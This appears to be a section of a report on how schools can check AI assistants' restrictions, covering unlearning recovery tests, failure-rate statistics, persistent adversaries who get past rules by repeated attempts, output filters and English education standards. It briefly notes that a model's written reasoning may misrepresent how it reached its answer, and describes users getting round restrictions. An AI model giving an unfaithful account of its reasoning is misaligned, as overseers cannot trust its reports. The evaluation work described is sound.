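*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-resistant chain of records that would let a verifier check whether a developer used a given sample in training. Full protection requires the developer to disclose the training data, while publishing only the weights gives partial protection. The developers of most leading commercial chatbots disclose neither, so for now a school usually has to trust the developer's account of what it left out of the training data.

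### Testing unlearning by trying to undo it

An unlearned model that fails to answer a question has passed only the easiest test. As Zhang and colleagues found in their study of unlearning, rewording the prompt can bring back many of the missing answers. A serious test therefore has to include attempts to restore the knowledge:

1. Ask the same questions before and after unlearning, in several wordings.
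2. Train a copy of the unlearned model further on ordinary text, and ask again.
3. Train another copy on a little of the removed material, and measure how fast the knowledge returns.
4. Give the same material to a model that never learned the subject, and compare the two.

Any capable model can learn a subject from text about it, so recovery alone doesn't prove that unlearning failed. But if the unlearned model recovers the subject much faster than a model that never knew it can learn it, the unlearned model probably still had much of the knowledge.

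A school can reword questions in a chat window, but the other steps require access to the model's weights. As Zhang and colleagues point out, further training produces a new model, so testing it doesn't directly show what a user could get from the released one. An employer that plans to train the model on its own manuals needs test results from both before and after that training.

The scoring method can also hide a failure to remove a fact from a model. If a test checks only for the original wording, a model that rephrases the fact could be scored as having forgotten it. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to score answers because a common measure of word overlap was often wrong about whether two answers meant the same thing.

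Passing all these tests proves only that these attempts failed, but it is much better evidence than a refusal, especially if the testers were free to choose their own attempts and didn't work for the developer.

### Reading the prompt and counting failures

A school that builds its own assistant can read its rule in the system prompt, correct vague wording and record every change. If the school buys an assistant, the supplier may keep the prompt private, and the model provider may add instructions that neither the school nor the supplier can read. Even a fully disclosed prompt would show only the model's instructions, not whether the model follows them.

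Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and it may mention the rule. Ansari found that some providers let customers read the full reasoning, while others return only a summary. The reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so a line such as "The parent forbids betting tips" doesn't prove that the model will comply.

Testers have to ask questions and count the failures. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how its institute does this. Researchers often repeat a prompt because the same words can produce different answers. The researchers first ask the company for information, but complete the assessment whether or not it replies.

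Suppose a school asks 300 questions that call for betting advice, and the assistant gives none. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. For 300 clean tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If pupils ask 20,000 such questions in a year, a 1% failure rate would give them 200 betting tips. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tests. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

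The same arithmetic shows how many tests a standard requires. Common Sense Media expects products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. A product that detected all of about 60 different disclosures would have enough evidence to support a claim that it meets this standard, but a 99.9% standard would require about 3,000, again all detected.

The tests also have to be independent. If the school asks 30 questions ten times each, and the assistant tends to treat every repeat of a question alike, the school has in effect run 30 tests rather than 300. The bound for new questions is then closer to 10%.

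Scoring mistakes also weaken the bound. The automatic judge in COPAL, the test of requests that fall under several rules, missed about 30% of errors. If such a judge found no failures in 300 answers, the bound would be about 1.4% instead of 1%.

### Why random tests don't cover a determined user

The 3/*n* rule bounds the failure rate only for questions like those in the test, not for questions a pupil chooses to find a failure.

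A pupil can get past a restriction just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 300 tests without a failure would be unsurprising, but a pupil who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A pupil who learns from each reply will probably need fewer attempts, and can share the successful wording with the whole class. The restriction might fail nearly every time against that wording, whatever its average failure rate.

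A model can pass tests that use plain requests and still fail against a persistent adversary. Varshney and colleagues measured a 0.2% failure rate for GPT-4o on plain requests. At that rate, a school would have about a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests, yet their persistent adversary got the same model to break a quarter of the rules.

Ansari's ratings follow a similar pattern, with 13 of the 20 mechanisms rated adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and only three against one with a state's resources. These ratings are judgements rather than measured failure rates. A second rater exactly matched Ansari's ratings on five of the seven mechanisms they compared.

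A school can have people or programs search for failures, and should report their results separately from those of the random tests. If they find none, no simple formula can bound what other searchers would find, because someone with more time or a different idea might succeed. The school can only report how long they searched, what access they had and how varied their attempts were.

### When the model changes

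A result also applies only to the version the school tested. Suppose a new model raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%. In 300 tests, the school would expect three failures before the change and six after it, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need about 2,300 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Rerunning a fixed set of difficult questions can reveal some changes sooner, but it doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

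The school may not know when to retest. Ansari notes that OpenAI notifies customers by email and on a web page before it retires a model, which helps developers who have chosen a particular version. A pupil using a finished product may be unable to choose which version they use.

Special hardware could certify which model and software produced an answer. In the documentation Ansari collected in May 2026, none of the four vendors offered such a certificate for complete answers. Ansari expects the underlying technology to take two to three years to reach customers. A school could use a certificate to match an answer to earlier test results for the same version, but the certificate would not show whether that version followed the rule.

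### Measuring an output filter

An output filter is easier to measure if testers can send it text directly. They collect answers, have people label each one as permitted or restricted under the school's policy, and compare the labels with the filter's decisions. This gives a miss rate for restricted answers and a false-block rate for permitted ones.

Whether an outsider can do this depends on the vendor. Ansari describes four designs:

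- Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure, with documented categories and thresholds.
- OpenAI offers a free classifier that developers can call separately from the model.
- Google gives customers a choice of five thresholds in each of four categories: hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit material.
- Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, a design that Ansari calls opaque, although developers receive a signal when the system stops an answer.

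A customer can send labelled examples to OpenAI's classifier and count its mistakes. If a filter works only as part of the whole service, the customer sees the combined result of the model and the filter, because the model may refuse a request before the filter has anything to block. The customer also can't learn a filter's error rates from the name or setting of its threshold. Google's four categories don't include betting, so a school that restricts betting content would need another filter for it.

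A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a filter misses 10 of 200 restricted answers, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. Checking the false-block rate takes a larger sample. In the earlier example with a million answers, that rate had to be about 0.05% or lower for nine in ten blocks to be right. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate is that low takes about 6,000 harmless answers with no false blocks.

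A filter's test results don't carry over to another policy, language or age group. A filter that recognises betting tips in English may miss them in Polish, and one tested on short chatbot answers may do worse on essays. Error rates can also change if the provider replaces the model behind the assistant, even when the filter stays the same. The new model may phrase borderline advice differently, so the school has to collect and label new answers.

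### What official standards ask suppliers to show

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026, sets the main official standards for AI products in schools in England. It requires products for pupils to "effectively and reliably" prevent access to harmful or inappropriate content. Filtering should work throughout a conversation, adjust to age and risk, cover several languages and common misspellings, and apply when pupils use a school account on their own phones.

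The standards also include several measures that would help a school check a product. Products should record prompts and responses, alert staff to attempts to get prohibited material and tell pupils why something was blocked. Suppliers should test with a diverse and realistic range of users, retest new versions before release and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". Suppliers that build on another company's model remain responsible for assuring the parts they didn't make.

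Under the standards, a pupil should face friction or need a teacher's approval before switching from coaching to a mode that gives full solutions more readily. Anyone with a pupil's account can check this in a few minutes. It is harder to check whether a filter works "reliably", because the standards set no maximum miss rate or false-block rate and no minimum number of tests. One supplier could test 50 questions and another 5,000, and both could call their filter reliable. The standards also focus on harmful content, so testing a school's own rules, such as a ban on one website, is left to the school.

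Ansari found a similar gap in the reports AI companies produce when they test their models' capabilities. Commercial tools for producing these reports already exist, but none of their vendors signs the results cryptographically. Readers therefore rely on the company to report honestly and completely. A signature would let readers detect later changes to the results, but a poorly chosen test would still be uninformative.

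Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department for Education plans to certify filtering tools and other products, focusing on whether they meet safety requirements. The department will run the scheme itself and may make it compulsory if too few suppliers take part. The proposals also cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

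A certificate's value will depend on whether certifiers test products or mainly read suppliers' documents. In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argues that existing schemes rely heavily on suppliers' documents and policy statements, with little independent verification of how systems behave. A UK scheme accredits school filters, but Powell cautions in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that accreditation "is not a guarantee" and that schools still need to test what they use.

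Schools in England already have to do some of this checking. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), since 1 September statutory guidance has required them to review their filtering and monitoring every year. Under the Department for Education's separate filtering standards, quoted in Smoothwall's *The 2026 DfE Filtering and Monitoring Standards*, schools should now also consider whether they need a system that can handle AI-generated content. The annual review is a good time for a school to rerun its test questions, but a provider may replace its model several times between reviews.
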